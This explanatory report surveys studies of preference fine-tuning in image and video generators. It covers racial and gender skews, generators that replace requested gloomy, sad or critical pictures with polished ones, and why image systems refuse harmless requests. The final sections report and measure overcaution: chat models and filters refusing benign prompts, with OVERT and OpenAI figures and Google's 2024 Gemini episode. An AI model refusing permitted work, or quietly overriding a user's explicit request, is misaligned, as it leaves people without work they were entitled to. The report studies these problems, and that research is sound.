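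| Reward model used for tuning | Published score for White people | Groups that appeared | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.64 | 4 | 89% |
| HPS v2.0 | 0.37 | 2 | 87% |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.43 | 2 | 93% |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 5 | 88% |

The score fell sharply with HPS mainly because fewer groups appeared. The share of White people hardly changed with HPS v2.0 and rose with HPS v2.1. Black and East Asian people, who had appeared in about 12 of the base model's 420 videos, appeared in none of the videos from either version. The paper's index of overall ethnic diversity didn't change significantly with any of the three reward models.

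### What a video result can show about images

The video results are relevant to image generators because the reward models judged each frame as a still picture. The researchers also used reward backpropagation, which works the same way for images. A preference that changes who appears in a video frame could plausibly change who appears in a picture.

The change may not be the same size in other image generators. This one began with nine men for every woman, so when tuning on HPS v2.1 pushed it towards women, its output became more balanced. If the same push acted on a generator that drew men and women equally often, only about 15 per cent of its people would be men, and the tuning would have created a skew.

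The training also mixed the reward with the ordinary objective of learning from real videos, and the researchers tried only one tuning method. Policy gradients or direct preference optimisation might have different effects. The researchers didn't test 200 more steps of ordinary training without a reward, so some of the change from the base model could come from the extra training. The extra training can't explain the differences between the three tuned models, which had the same training apart from the reward.

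In videos, tuning made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame. With HPS v2.1, the share of videos with the same ethnicity label in all 16 sampled frames rose from 57 to 83 per cent. The researchers worry that this consistency makes stereotypes more convincing. The rise may partly reflect better image quality, since clearer faces would be easier to label consistently.

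### Preference data built to favour one gender

The researchers also tuned the video generator on the two reward models they had trained, one to favour men and the other to favour women. To train these reward models, they paired pictures of a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same activity. They marked the man's picture as preferred throughout one dataset and the woman's throughout the other. Each dataset had 2.94 million of these pairs, plus 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 without faces.

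| Dataset used for the reward model | Gap in scores | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 90% |
| The man always wins | 1.53 | 98% |
| The woman always wins | −0.74 | 65% |

This is the clearest evidence that preference data can cause a gender skew, because the two datasets differed only in who won the comparisons. The starting point also matters a lot, since about two thirds of the people in the resulting videos were men even when the woman won every comparison between a man and a woman.

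The researchers chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would leave the generator's existing skew in place. The KL-penalty formula supports this, since giving every group the same score preserves the base model's proportions. They suggest that developers could look for a mixture of the two datasets that brings the output close to balance, but they didn't test any.

A single mixture might not suit every group. With the dataset that favoured women, men made up 55 per cent of East Asian people in the videos but 70 per cent of Black people. Activities also differed, with sleeping, stretching and reading among the most sensitive to both reward models. Developers would also have to decide what balance they wanted. The researchers recommend consulting the affected communities, and warn that the same method could be used to exclude a group on purpose.

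### Equal scores for different people

*MJ-Bench* includes a separate test of bias, based on pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. Chen and colleagues used editing models to vary the person's age, race and gender. For occupations, they also varied nationality and religion. They reasoned that a fair judge should give all versions of a picture the same score. Their main measure is the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a fixed threshold.

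The table also reports a test of whether each model scores a clean picture higher than a distorted or blurred copy, with ties counted as mistakes. LLaVA and GPT-4V are vision-language models that the researchers prompted for a score.

| Judge | Pairs with nearly equal scores | Clean picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 31% | 84% |
| ImageReward | 41% | 64% |
| HPS v2.1 | 55% | 67% |
| CLIP | 57% | 34% |
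| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-4V | 79% | 90% |

PickScore looks the least fair of these six, but it also spreads its scores more widely, so any difference between two pictures, such as a small flaw left by the editing model, is more likely to push the gap between their scores over the threshold. LLaVA has the highest share of nearly equal scores, but it rarely detects damage to a picture, and a judge that gave every picture the same score would get a perfect result on the fairness test. GPT-4V does well on both tests, which shows that a model can detect flaws without scoring people very differently. The measure doesn't show which group a reward model favours.

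Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the preferences of six judges. People ranked the six tuned models for bias, with 1 as the best rank. The model tuned on GPT-4o's preferences did best, with an average rank of 2.10, followed by HPS v2.1's with 2.21. GPT-4V's came fourth with 2.57, although GPT-4V had done much better than HPS v2.1 in the scoring test. The ranking left out the untuned model, so it can't show whether any of the six judges increased or reduced the generator's bias.

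### Which way the skew goes

The studies often report different results for the same reward model. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranks White people highest, but in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, both versions of HPS scored White people slightly below average. The difference may come from the pictures, since the first study used matched faces and people at work, and the second used FLUX-generated scenes of everyday activities. Abdel Magid and colleagues also call the model only HPS and cite the paper that introduced version 2, leaving it unclear which version they used. The gender results show that versions 2.0 and 2.1 can behave very differently.

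The effects also differ between reward models. ImageReward turned many women into men during noise optimisation, whereas tuning a video generator on PickScore made it produce more women. PickScore had the strongest sexualising effect, but it isn't among the three models that Abdel Magid and colleagues single out for turning people White.

Preference fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on race or gender. The direction of the effect depends on the reward model, its version and any other rewards combined with it. In all five video runs that used a single reward model, gender representation shifted in the direction of the score gap, but the size of the gap was a poor guide to the size of the shift. No comparable experiment has yet linked a reward model's racial preferences to the race of the people a tuned generator depicts.

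## Does the model override requests for ugly, sad or disturbing pictures?

A generator tuned on human preferences sometimes draws a clean, bright picture when the user asked for a blurred or gloomy one. In one set of tests, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP did this often, while a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore followed such requests about as often as its base model.

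Fine-tuning can make a model override these requests because the reward model gives a single score for both how well a picture matches the prompt and how much people like looking at it. The two go together for most prompts, but they conflict when the user wants something that most people find unattractive. Suppose a prompt asks for an exhausted doctor under ugly strip lighting. If matching the prompt adds 0.3 to the score and polish adds 0.5, a polished picture that ignores the request scores 0.2 higher than a faithful one. If the base model follows the request 80 per cent of the time, training would lower that to 35 per cent, by the KL-penalty formula with β at 0.1. If matching the prompt added 0.7 instead, the same training would raise it to 97 per cent.

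Whether the model overrides such requests depends on how much weight the score gives to matching the prompt. The annotation instructions for HPDv2, for example, prioritize appeal over matching the prompt.

### Asking for blur and gloom

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that reward models and generators pull ugly, sad or disturbing pictures back towards a polished average. They took 300 random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four undesirable features, such as poor lighting or dull colour. They took the descriptions of these features from the guidelines for VisionReward, a dataset in which people rated pictures on many separate qualities. One rewritten prompt asks for a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, in faded colours that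 suggest loneliness and anxiety.

Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A language model that can process images then judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. The generator succeeded if the judge chose the picture made from that prompt, even by a small margin.

The table also gives average HPS v3 scores. Guo and colleagues scored both pictures against the original caption, so a generator that follows the rewritten prompt should score much lower in the last column than in the one before it.

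| Generator | Success | HPS v3, original caption | HPS v3, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 56.0% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO | 36.3% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev tuned with Pref-GRPO | 59.7% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 78.3% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | 71.7% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | 58.0% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
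| The same, tuned on GenEval | 72.3% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 68.7% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 99.0% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux, the DanceGRPO version of FLUX.1-dev, lost about a third of the original model's successes. Playground 2.5, which the researchers treat as a tuned variant of SDXL, did significantly worse than SDXL. The two-point drop after tuning on PickScore could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57). Tuning on GenEval made little difference.

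The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually followed the rewritten prompts far enough to count as a success, but not as far as the original model did. The rewritten prompts lowered the original model's average score by 5.2 points and the PickScore version's by only 2.8, a shortfall of almost half. A second automatic scorer, which rates the requested features separately, puts the shortfall at only about a seventh. DanceFlux hardly responded to the rewritten prompts, and its pictures for them scored higher on average than Nano Banana's pictures for ordinary captions.

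### Other explanations for the drop

The SDXL comparison is the weakest of the three. Playground 2.5 shares SDXL's design, but its developers trained it separately, so preference tuning isn't the only difference between them. Playground's HPS v3 score also fell by about as much as SDXL's with the rewritten prompts.

DanceFlux and the PickScore version each allow a before-and-after comparison, because each is compared with the model it started from. But Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev had probably already had some aesthetic tuning. If so, a comparison with it leaves out the effects of that earlier tuning.

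DanceFlux may also have become worse at following prompts in general. In Chen and colleagues' tests, tuning FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO lowered its score on GenEval, whose prompts don't ask for anything ugly. Some of the fall in success is probably due to this general decline.

To check whether DanceFlux only had trouble starting an ugly picture, the researchers gave it ugly pictures that Nano Banana had successfully made and had it rework them using the same prompts. DanceFlux cleaned them up, raising their HPS v3 scores by an average of 3.1 points. FLUX.1 Krea raised them by 2.2 points. The researchers didn't report the same test for FLUX.1-dev, so it's unclear how much of the cleanup came from DanceFlux's tuning.

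The success rates also depend on the language model that judged the pictures, although the researchers checked its judgments against those of 18 people. The prompts are unusual because a language model wrote them from a list of faults. Few users would ask for a photograph full of "chaotic, unfinished visual noise", so the results don't show how often people run into the problem.

Nano Banana's 99 per cent shows that a generator can draw nearly all of these prompts. But the researchers retried whenever it returned no picture, until it produced one, so someone who tried each prompt once would have succeeded less often.

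### What the reward models prefer

Guo and colleagues gave each reward model a rewritten prompt and the two pictures, then checked whether the picture that fitted the prompt scored higher. They treated the language model's choice as the right answer and left out ties. The table includes AUROC, which measures how well scores separate two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

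| Scoring model | Chose the picture that fitted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPS v3 | 38.1% | 0.39 |

BLIP and CLIP, which had no training on human preferences, did best, so the prompts can't have been too difficult for models of this kind. PickScore, which was built from CLIP, and ImageReward, which was built from BLIP, both did worse than the originals, apparently because preference training had led them to give less weight to the prompt.

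The percentages overstate how well some of these models did. The published figures imply that the uglier picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a model that always chose it would have scored about 90 per cent without using the prompt. Always choosing the uglier picture wouldn't raise a model's AUROC, and BLIP and CLIP still rank first on that measure and HPS v3 last, which makes the main finding more secure.

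Each later version of HPS in the table did worse than the one before. In one example, the prompt asked for a dim, faded picture of the bus, but HPS v3 scored that picture 11.89 and the ordinary one 14.56. The results also fit how generators behaved after tuning on these scorers. PickScore usually chose the right picture, and tuning on it barely lowered success. HPS v2.1 was close to guessing, and success fell far more for DanceFlux, which was tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. This is suggestive at most, because there are only two generators and they also differ in other ways.

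The researchers also scored famous paintings, using factual captions. HPS v3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, more than two standard deviations below the average of 12.1 for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures. About 10,000 other artworks also scored significantly lower than generated pictures. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that paintings may be unfamiliar to reward models built for generated images, but argue that a generator trained on such scores would learn to avoid these styles, whatever the reason for the low scores.

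Preference training depends on differences in score between pictures made for the same prompt. If every picture in the style of Munch loses seven points, their order stays the same and training doesn't push the generator away from the style. It does so only if a glossy picture that ignores the style scores higher for that prompt. The test with pairs of pictures measures whether this happens.

### Anger, fear and sadness

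For a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces with Nano Banana and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. They then used each scoring model to compare the happy face with the edited one, given a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Scoring model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPS v2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
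| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPS v3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt was for an angry face, HPS v3 scored the happy one higher 81 per cent of the time. The editing could account for some of this, because the happy face was always the original and any flaw left by the editing would lower the angry face's score. This would affect a reward model trained to detect flaws more than it would affect BLIP.

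The researchers also asked generators for emotional faces, with prompts that mentioned the emotion only once among neutral details. They used BLIP to score how well each picture showed the emotion, from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
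| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

After tuning, the generator became worse at depicting all three negative emotions and better at depicting happiness. A general decline in following prompts would have lowered all four scores, so this is better evidence of an override than the fall in success on blurred and gloomy scenes. Mannering and colleagues had found a similar preference in HPS v2.1 itself when they requested an unattractive face and noise optimisation turned it into an attractive one.

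### The anti-war picture

Guo and colleagues then tried prompts for social criticism, including one for an anti-war picture showing the horror of war. Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Krea kept the horror, while DanceFlux produced a clean scene with a warm, even happy feeling. FLUX.1-dev fell in between. Playground 2.5 also kept the critical features, although it had done badly on the blurred and gloomy prompts. HPS v3 gave DanceFlux's picture the highest score of the five, 15.0, and Nano Banana's 11.9.

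In a conference poster, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that HPS v3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher than FLUX.1 Krea's in all 20 pairs involving social criticism, on subjects such as pollution, inequality and censorship. But DanceFlux was trained to score well on an earlier version of HPS, so its pictures might score higher on any subject. A comparison on prompts about holidays or pets would show whether social criticism makes a difference.

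The researchers choose not to measure how critical the pictures are, because they consider such judgements too subjective. Instead, they publish a large uncurated set for readers to examine. People could still compare pairs of pictures without knowing which generator made each, and judge which better conveys the prompt's message. Without such a comparison, the evidence that tuning weakens political criticism consists of examples, whereas the evidence about emotions includes measurements before and after tuning.

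### The glossy look and FLUX.1 Krea

Users had complained about a common "AI look" before these tests. *the rise of opinionated models* describes it as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur, and finds it in pictures from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* also lists overly smooth textures and generic compositions.

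Krea, a company that makes image tools, released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs in July 2025. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes it as an "opinionated" model that overcomes the oversaturated look. The Krea team tuned a raw version of FLUX to their own stated taste. According to Guo and colleagues, the team argues that averaging many people's preferences leads to a compromise that satisfies nobody.

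If half of users want grainy black-and-white film and the other half want saturated colour, a model tuned to the average may produce soft pastel images that are nobody's first choice. Developers can avoid that compromise by choosing a particular style and saying so, which lets users who dislike it know to choose another model.

FLUX.1 Krea followed 78 per cent of the rewritten prompts, the best result in the FLUX family, although it had gone through preference tuning. Guo and colleagues suggest that Krea's narrower taste may have made it easier to follow unusual requests, or that it may have helped to start from a raw model, with no earlier tuning, and tune it only a little. The test can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include the raw model. Tuning that model to an average taste by the same amount would show whether a declared taste helps.

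Krea designed its next model, from 2026, to produce a variety of looks instead of a single one. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles. They trace part of the problem to the selection of training images, because automatic quality filters may reject a blurred photograph even when the blur is deliberate. For the initial training data, they used quality scores to remove only extremely poor images and didn't give high-scoring ones extra weight. They also excluded AI-generated images because they had found that even a small proportion biased the model's output.

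### Richly detailed pictures

Reward models can also undervalue pictures that contain more than the prompt mentions. In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, explained this with an approximate formula for the CLIP score:

score ≈ information shared by picture and prompt / √(information in prompt × information in picture)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A picture that shows all of it plus 5 units of extra detail scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 units of extra detail, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50, even though the picture still shows everything in the prompt. Reward models built on CLIP or BLIP can inherit this bias against extra detail.

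Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich users' prompts, then used them to generate more detailed pictures. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. PickScore fell only from 22.034 to 22.012, which under its formula means almost no preference. In a separate test on pairs of pictures, PickScore gave the more detailed one the higher score 75 per cent of the time, HPS v2 72 per cent, ImageReward 58 per cent and CLIP 53 per cent. The failure to favour more detailed pictures is therefore much clearer in CLIP and ImageReward than in PickScore and HPS v2.

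These figures also rest on the assumption that the richer picture is better. Ba and colleagues ranked it first because of the prompt that produced it, but a user who asked for a bowl on a table might not want flowers, curtains and a sunset as well.

They trained two new scoring models. One measures how much of the prompt the picture contains, and doesn't penalise additions. The other ignores the prompt and scores only the picture's appeal. Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts, and 71 per cent of the time they preferred those from the generator tuned on the second scoring model to those from the base generator. This is good evidence that people like the added polish on ordinary prompts. But a score that ignores the prompt can't favour blur when the user asks for it, so tuning on that score alone could make the overrides that Guo and colleagues describe more common.

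CLIP's results in the two studies show that matching the prompt can conflict with pleasing the average rater. CLIP did well in the study where the correct choice was the picture that followed an unattractive prompt, but did little better than guessing in the one where it was the richer picture.

### Is it censorship?

Guo and colleagues call it "censorship" when a model cleans up critical pictures. By this they mean that training weakens certain forms of expression, whatever the motive, and they accept that developers probably didn't intend it. They distinguish this from content moderation because the system, instead of refusing the request, gives the user a picture with the criticism removed. They also argue that developers are deciding in advance what users can express, and that this may protect a company's reputation more than it serves the user.

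The researchers expect the effect to reinforce itself. Users who keep getting glossy pictures may come to associate gloss with quality, and their later choices become training data for the next model. They present this as a risk and haven't tested it.

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (Li, 2026), a workshop poster, compares preference tuning to the Paris Salon of the 1860s, the official exhibition whose jury rejected painters who later became famous. Li argues that new artistic movements begin with work that would get a low reward, and that the remedy is for people to supply constraints, not for developers to build a better reward. The results for CLIP and BLIP suggest that better rewards could still help, since both usually recognised when an unattractive picture matched the prompt.

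Most users presumably want attractive pictures. Someone who types "a doctor" probably doesn't want a blurred image. Lee and colleagues criticise the uniform look of polished generators but still call them effective production tools. Guo and colleagues say that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, as long as it follows the user's explicit requests for something else.

The two sides therefore disagree less about defaults than the word "censorship" suggests. The popularity of attractive pictures is a good reason to draw a tidy doctor when the prompt leaves the choice open, but it doesn't justify drawing a smiling doctor when the user asked for a grieving one. A developer could argue that such requests are rare and that serving them would make ordinary pictures worse, but the tests give little support to the second objection. FLUX.1 Krea and Nano Banana followed far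 more of the unusual prompts than DanceFlux and still scored about 12 on HPS v3 for ordinary captions, close to FLUX.1-dev's score.

"Censorship" also usually implies that someone can keep a message from being seen. A user whose anti-war picture comes out too cheerful can try another generator, and several others in this test followed the prompt. The charge of censorship would be stronger if most generators used the same reward models, or if one company's system became hard to avoid.

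Guo and colleagues want developers to let users control how strongly general preferences apply, to recruit more varied annotators, and to disclose what they optimise for. The first is already technically possible for models tuned through added weights, because developers can scale those weights down, as Clark and colleagues did. Users can also try negative guidance, which steers a generator away from features they list, such as sharpness or bright colour. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it sometimes worked better than Nano Banana but needed careful adjustment.

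For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues changed the reward instead. They broke each prompt into separate requirements and checked the picture against each one, so that a picture couldn't earn this reward just by being attractive. If the requirements included heavy blur, a blurred picture would earn that part of the reward. But the training also included a separate reward for aesthetics, which could still favour a sharp picture.

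## Why do image systems refuse harmless requests?

Image systems refuse harmless requests mainly because their safety checks misclassify those requests as harmful. Most of these checks are outside the generator, either in a chat model that handles the request or in filters on the prompt and the finished picture. Fine-tuning a generator on human preferences can make some kinds of picture rarer, but a model that only produces images can't decline a request. Preference training leads to refusals mainly when it is applied to the chat model.

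### Where a refusal can arise

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, ChatGPT could stop a request at three points, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The chat model could decline to start the image generator. If it went ahead, classifiers could block the prompt or an uploaded picture. After the system made a picture, further checks could withhold it. One of these checks was a model OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies.

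Content can also disappear in the generator itself, which always produces some picture but can learn to draw something else.

| Part of the system | What the user gets | Role of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model that handles or rewrites the request | A refusal in words, or a picture made from an altered prompt | Usually part of the model's training |
| Prompt filter | An error or a standard refusal | Usually none directly |
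| Generator | A different picture | Can make some content rarer |
| Filter on the finished picture | An error or a blacked-out picture | Usually none directly |

Developers train most filters to detect prompts or pictures that break a rule. People may have labelled the examples, but they judged whether the rules allowed each one rather than which of two pictures was better. The distinction from preference training is less clear for newer filters. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each prompt against the company's policies. That model has probably had preference training itself.

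Chat models and image generators are also merging. GPT-4o generates images itself, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* describes an image model based on the language model Gemini 3 Pro. Preference training for conversation could therefore affect whether such a model refuses an image request.

### How caution spreads

Developers can teach a chat model when to decline by having people compare its possible responses. When the request is for gore, people prefer a refusal, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score refusals higher for similar requests. But a harmless request can use many of the same words, so the reward model may score a refusal higher for that request too.

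Suppose that, before this training, the chat model refuses the medical teacher's request for an image of a doctor stitching a bleeding wound 2 per cent of the time. A refusal scores 1.0 higher than going ahead when the request is for gore, and 0.3 of that advantage carries over to the teacher's request. With β at 0.1, the KL-penalty formula multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(3), or about 20. The model now refuses the teacher 29 per cent of the time, even though no annotator judged the request harmful. Developers can reduce the carry-over by adding comparisons that favour going ahead with harmless requests about wounds.

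Filters can make similar mistakes. A typical filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. If the teacher's request scores 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 blocks it, while a request for a bowl of fruit still passes.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found this pattern in chat models that accept pictures as input. It compared refusals of harmless text prompts with and without a blank picture attached. The blank picture led to many more refusals of prompts that merely seemed harmful, but not of neutral ones. The researchers call this "a threshold shift rather than blanket caution". The models answered questions instead of making pictures, so the study supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure it in image systems.

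A model can learn to refuse one subject without refusing unrelated, harmless ones. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model that handles both text and images to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The tuned models refused most prompts that mentioned feet and never refused prompts for safe subjects, though refusal rates varied considerably between training runs. The safe prompts apparently came from the object benchmark GenEval. A harder test would have included harmless subjects closely related to feet, such as shoes or a medical diagram of an ankle.

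### Suppressing content in the generator

Human feedback can also remove content from a generator's weights. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, applied such a method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It has four steps:

1. Make pictures from prompts that name the unwanted content, and have people judge them. For nudity, people answered yes or no. For bleeding or an artist's style, they ranked the pictures.
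2. Train a reward model on these judgements. Here, a higher score means more of the unwanted content.
3. Take the 50 highest-scoring pictures and learn an artificial word, v, that leads the generator to make pictures like them.
4. Fine-tune the generator so that v no longer has any effect.

The last step reduces the penalty

[ prediction(noisy image, v) − prediction(noisy image, no prompt) ]²

where each prediction is the network's estimate of the noise. When the penalty reaches zero, the generator responds to v as if the user had typed nothing. It has learned to ignore the concept and still produces a picture.

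Five people supplied 650 answers about nudity in three hours. The researchers then made 5,000 pictures from prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". A detector classed 74.18 per cent of the original model's pictures as unsafe. Fine-tuning with the word "nudity" instead of the human feedback cut this to 2.78 per cent, and fine-tuning with the feedback cut it to 0.28 per cent, so most of the fall came from the fine-tuning method. The prompts didn't ask for nudity, so suppressing it in this test probably brought the pictures closer to what most users would want.

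The suppression also affected content the researchers had not meant to remove. When they removed a painter's style, pictures in that style changed by an average LPIPS distance of 0.288, and pictures in other artists' styles changed by half as much, 0.144. Without human feedback, the same fine-tuning changed the other artists' pictures by 0.234, so the feedback made this method more precise. But for five of the six other removal methods Kim and colleagues tested, adding the feedback increased the change in other artists' pictures.

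These side effects override the user's request without any sign that something is missing. Kim and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of ordinary preference fine-tuning. Their result shows that developers can use feedback to suppress a concept deliberately, but it doesn't show how often ordinary tuning does so by accident.

### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added an image feature to its Gemini chat app, using a separate generator called Imagen 2. Three weeks later, it stopped the feature from drawing people after users complained about inaccurate and offensive pictures. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

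Raghavan names two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts entirely. According to one press report, Gemini rejected requests for pictures of white people but accepted similar requests for other groups. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

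He doesn't say that RLHF caused either fault. "Tuning" could mean preference training or instructions given to the chat model. Press accounts pointed to the layer that rewrites prompts. If that layer added a mix of ethnicities to every request for a picture of people, Imagen 2 would produce inaccurate historical pictures without any change to its weights. The refusals must have come from another part of the system, such as the chat model or a filter, because Imagen 2 couldn't decline in words.

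Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google let users generate pictures of people again. Google has since restored the feature and moved from a separate generator to image models built on Gemini itself.

### Testing prompts that only look harmful

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of refusals. Its benchmark has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including privacy, copyright, self-harm and violence. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

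The researchers started mostly from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. The same model then screened out harmful prompts. People who checked samples of the remaining prompts agreed that more than 92 per cent in each category were harmless. Finally, the researchers gave each prompt to another model eight times and kept those it refused often. Because the benchmark uses deliberately difficult prompts, it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a refusal.

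They also wrote 1,785 unsafe counterparts. The table gives results for the unsafe set and a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts. The researchers tested DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT by hand, using 100 prompts per category. A result counts as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
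| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Stable Diffusion itself accepts every prompt, so its few refusals all came from an external filter that the researchers had attached. DALL-E 3 refused far more often in ChatGPT than through the API, the interface for programmers. The gap was largest for prompts about individuals' privacy, where ChatGPT refused 88 per cent and the API 7.5 per cent. If both used the same generator, the difference can't come from its weights. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's filter settings were stricter, but the chat model could also have declined many of the requests.

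FLUX1.1 Pro relies on a filter that checks finished pictures, and its results fit that design. It refused 86.5 per cent of the harmless prompts about violence but only 14.5 per cent of those about individuals' privacy. A picture can show blood, but it rarely shows whether personal information in it is private. The tests used FLUX's strictest setting, so other users may have met fewer refusals.

Systems that handled unsafe prompts better also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. However, DALL-E 3 through the API did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so a better check can reduce both kinds of error. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused harmless prompts more often than unsafe ones, which a stricter policy can't explain.

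Some refusals that look like mistakes may be deliberate. *OVERT* treats educational uses of copyrighted material as harmless, but a company may choose to refuse them. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation, it began allowing pictures of adult public figures, which it had tried to prevent altogether in DALL-E. It also began refusing requests for images in the style of living artists. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behaviour described a general move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas".

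### What developers and newer tests report

OpenAI's 2025 addendum is unusually informative because it reports the same tests run first with only the filters, then with the chat model also able to refuse. The table converts OpenAI's published success rates into error rates.

| Test prompts | Unsafe result, filters only | Unsafe result, with chat model | Wrong refusal, filters only | Wrong refusal, with chat model |
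|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model reduced unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points and increased wrong refusals by 8.5. OpenAI attributes the chat model's refusals to safety measures in its post-training, the stage that usually includes preference training. This is the closest any published figure comes to linking preference training with refusals in an image system. But post-training can include other methods, such as imitating written examples, and OpenAI doesn't separate them.

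OpenAI's later reports give no rate for wrong refusals. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the prompt and picture checks together caught 96.1 per cent of the rule-breaking pictures in a test with difficult prompts. OpenAI also trained the system's thinking mode, which reasons before drawing, to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. Thinking mode produced rule-breaking pictures in 6.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode. If thinking mode mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user may get a milder picture instead of a refusal.

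OpenAI reports that the more detailed version of Images 2.5 produced a safe picture for 77.0 per cent of prompts designed to break the company's rules. The system blocked 21.9 per cent and let an unsafe picture through for 1.09 per cent. The test included no harmless prompts, so a system that refused everything would have had a perfect safety result.

Outside researchers have found that current systems differ widely in how often they return no picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes using neutral descriptions of scenes, such as a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of requests, mostly ones related to race, religion or profession, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3 per cent. Dai and colleagues built the prompts from known stereotypes, so these rates probably don't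 apply to ordinary use. Some of the missing pictures may also reflect technical failures. The study's measure of Nano Banana 2's stereotypes covers only the pictures it returned.

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tested tools for interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 also refused a harmless request for an "escape from the mental hospital map".

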